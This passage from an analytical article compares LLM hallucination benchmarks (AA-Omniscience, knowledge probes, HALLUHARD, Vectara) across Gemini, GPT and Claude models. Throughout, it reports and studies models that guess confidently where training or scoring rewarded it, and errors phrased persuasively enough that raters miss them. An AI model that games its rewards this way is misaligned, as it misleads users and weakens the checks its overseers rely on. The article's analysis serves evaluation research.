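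That matters for the last step in the Google series, because Gemini 4 Carbon's figures come from the new version. Fable 5.1 offers a rough check, since Artificial Analysis tested it on both. Its index rose from 43 on the old version to 46 on the new one, and its accuracy from 67% to 68%. If the change affected Gemini models as little, it explains almost none of the drop from 22% wrong to 5%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%.

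Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models' overall ability. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the current index, and one minus the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate makes up another 5%. By contrast, "I don't know" nearly always earned no credit on the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025.

If a model with GPT-5.5's results (57 right, 37 wrong and 6 neither) guessed on two of those 6 questions and got one right and one wrong, its index score would fall by 0.12 points. The accuracy component would rise by 0.10, but the other component would fall by 0.22, because wrong answers would go from 37 of the 43 responses that weren't right to 38 of 42.

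However, the formula also wrongly penalises replacing an abstention with a right answer. If the same model did this once, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.10 for the rate, which would rise from 37 in 43 to 37 in 42. A model that guesses this much therefore gains nothing from the extra right answer. The net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, doesn't have this flaw.

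It is unclear whether such scoring changed how developers train their models. Google's error rates fell, as one would expect if it had, and a company that wants to lead a ranking has an obvious reason to respond to how it is scored. But Google may have reduced guessing because its customers complained, or for reasons it hasn't made public.

### What a model knows and what it will answer

A change in guessing is easier to recognise with a separate estimate of how much a model knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) builds one from 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest cover well-known people and places. Harder ones ask for the founding year of an obscure institution, or for a little-cited computer scientist's field and one verifiable item of their work. Requiring the item stops a model from passing by guessing a plausible field.

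Li mainly wanted to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. A model can't work out the year a student contest began, so it has to store the year, which takes parameters. On 93 open models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and size accounted for 91% of the variation. The estimates for individual models have a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction.

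Among models of the same size, release date made almost no difference to factual accuracy. Some researchers have argued that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that held for facts, accuracy should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of the same size. Li measured 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If stored knowledge depends mainly on size, it should change little between two versions of a model of similar size, while how often the model guesses can change with a modest adjustment to training. Wei, Yang and colleagues removed about two thirds of a small model's wrong answers by changing the reward for one kind of response. Wrong answers fell by almost half between two Gemini versions while accuracy barely changed, so the most likely cause is a different policy on when to answer. The same reasoning applies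 to OpenAI's o4-mini and its successor, which were about equally accurate on SimpleQA but abstained at very different rates.

Abstaining can also make a newer model appear to have lost knowledge. Li scores a refusal as an error because the aim is to measure knowledge. Refusals can lower a model's score by tens of percentage points on questions it could have answered, so Li treats the estimates of model size as lower bounds for models with heavy safety training. Li's figures imply that 15 points of accuracy correspond to roughly a tenfold difference in size. A newer model that refuses more often could therefore appear at least ten times smaller than its predecessor, even if it has lost no knowledge.

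A model that knows more can also make fewer errors without any change in when it chooses to answer. Li has long asked new models what they know about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by a student group at the University of Science and Technology of China. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew of the contest but made up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. Developers describe both kinds of progress as less hallucination, but only a change in when the model answers is evidence about what its training rewarded.

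A changed policy still doesn't reveal whether raters or an automatic grader had rewarded the old one.

### Long answers with citations

AA-Omniscience and Li's probes use short answers that a grader can check against a key. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) was designed to be closer to how people use chatbots. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, two per conversation according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Each question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

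For the three subjects other than programming, a judging system built on language models splits each answer into claims and looks up the cited sources, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The hallucination rate is the share of verifiable claims that are hallucinated. In one example, an answer cites the real SimpleQA paper but says it includes questions on time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For programming, the judge checks the whole response for packages or functions that don't exist.

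Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at about 30% with web search and about 60% without it. The Decoder reported a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. OpenAI tested the same model on prompts typical of ChatGPT use and found errors in 0.8% of claims.

Several differences contribute to that gap. Fan and colleagues chose questions that need obscure information, and half of their research questions were based on papers with between 5 and 30 citations. Errors in early turns carried over into later ones. They also required sources to support the model's claims, so a true statement with the wrong source attached failed, while OpenAI's grader looked for factual errors. Neither figure measures how often GPT-5.2 hallucinates in general.

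A claim-based rate also treats abstention differently from AA-Omniscience. If a model declines to answer, it makes no claims, so neither the numerator nor the denominator changes. A model that made half as many claims, with the same proportion unsupported, would have the same rate but mislead its readers half as often.

Fan and colleagues found that letting a model reason before answering reduced hallucinations, but that more reasoning effort did not always reduce them further. They also found that even with search, models still often located an appropriate source but attributed details to it that it didn't contain.

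When assessing whether a source supports a claim, their judge agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That check covered only about 120 claims on research questions, so the judge's error could be larger in the other subjects.

### Summaries of a text the model can see

In 2025, the New York Times relied mainly on Vectara's test, which measures how often models add invented material to summaries. That August, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported rates of 1.8% for GPT-4, 1.49% for GPT-4o and 1.4% for GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 had scored 6.8% that spring. On this test, GPT-5, OpenAI's new flagship, did not show the worsening that had made headlines in May.

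Newer figures look much worse, with CodingFleet listing 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Opus 4.7 in 2026. Vectara changed its test in between, so the jump from 1.4% to 9.3% doesn't reliably show whether OpenAI's models deteriorated. Models tested on the same version can still be compared.

That comparison reverses the order of the two companies on AA-Omniscience:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Better model |
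|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, correct | 57% | 46% | GPT-5.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, wrong | 37% | 20% | Opus 4.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate | 86% | 36% | Opus 4.7 |
| Vectara, unsupported summaries | 9.3% | 12.0% | GPT-5.5 |

These results are consistent because a summary doesn't depend on which facts the model has stored. Abstaining helps Opus 4.7 on obscure questions but hardly at all in Vectara's test. A buyer who asked only which model "hallucinates less" would get different answers from different leaderboards.

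### Whether the 2025 rise lasted

On short factual questions, every developer in the table had a lower error rate in 2026 than with its first model listed, and those newer models reason before answering. Even at a high reasoning setting, Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 5% of the questions wrong. OpenAI's error rate fell before its models became less willing to guess. GPT-5.5 still answered wrongly on 86% of the questions it didn't get right, whereas Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary chat model from 2024, did so on 51%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). That announcement also reports that Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates when the benchmark launched, so companies already differed widely in how readily their models guessed.

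The evidence on summaries is less encouraging. CodingFleet, which compared Vectara's leaderboard with AA-Omniscience, reports that reasoning modes raised hallucination two- to threefold across all model families. Fan and colleagues found the opposite in conversations with citations, and the experiments that varied how long one model reasoned mostly found lower error rates or no change. The task may account for some of the disagreement, though none of these comparisons tests this. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact or check a source, but it may also lead a model to add its own conclusions when summarising a document.

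The benchmarks all show that leading models have become more accurate on hard factual questions, and most show that they give fewer wrong answers than a year earlier. The results differ on which company's models are most reliable and whether reasoning helps, but these differences have little to do with raters.

### Errors that a reader would miss

None of these tests measures whether a person would have noticed the error. AA-Omniscience is particularly unsuited to measuring this because models must reply with only the answer. A reply of "28.0" has no confident tone, invented quotation or citation, so it can't contain the features that misled raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

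Even if readers get worse at catching errors, they can miss fewer of them if the error rate falls enough. Suppose readers caught 53% of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers, the share that Wen and colleagues measured before preference training. They would miss errors on about 19% of all questions. To miss as many with Gemini 3.1 Pro, they would have to catch only about 15% of its wrong answers. They couldn't miss that many with Gemini 4 Carbon, because only about 5% of its answers were wrong. On these questions, at least, Google's later models almost certainly leave readers with fewer false beliefs.

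OpenAI's improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is too small to rule out that more falsehoods get past readers. If readers caught 53% of GPT-5's errors, they would miss errors on about 23% of the questions. If they caught only 30% of GPT-5.5's errors, the detection rate Wen and colleagues measured after preference training, they would miss errors on 26%, even though the published error rate fell by a quarter.

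Persuasion matters in the kind of answer HalluHard tests, and the errors are probably hard to spot. Fan and colleagues write that users have difficulty detecting them, though they didn't measure this. When two postgraduate students checked the benchmark's judge, they needed around 10 hours for 10 responses because they first had to understand the cited papers. The Google rater whose time limit fell to 15 minutes per task could not have checked responses that thoroughly.

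Researchers could use the same material to measure how well people detect unsupported claims. The judge has already marked these claims in each answer, so they could show readers the answers with a fixed time limit and count how many of the marked claims the readers question. Repeating this for each new model would give the trend that current leaderboards lack.
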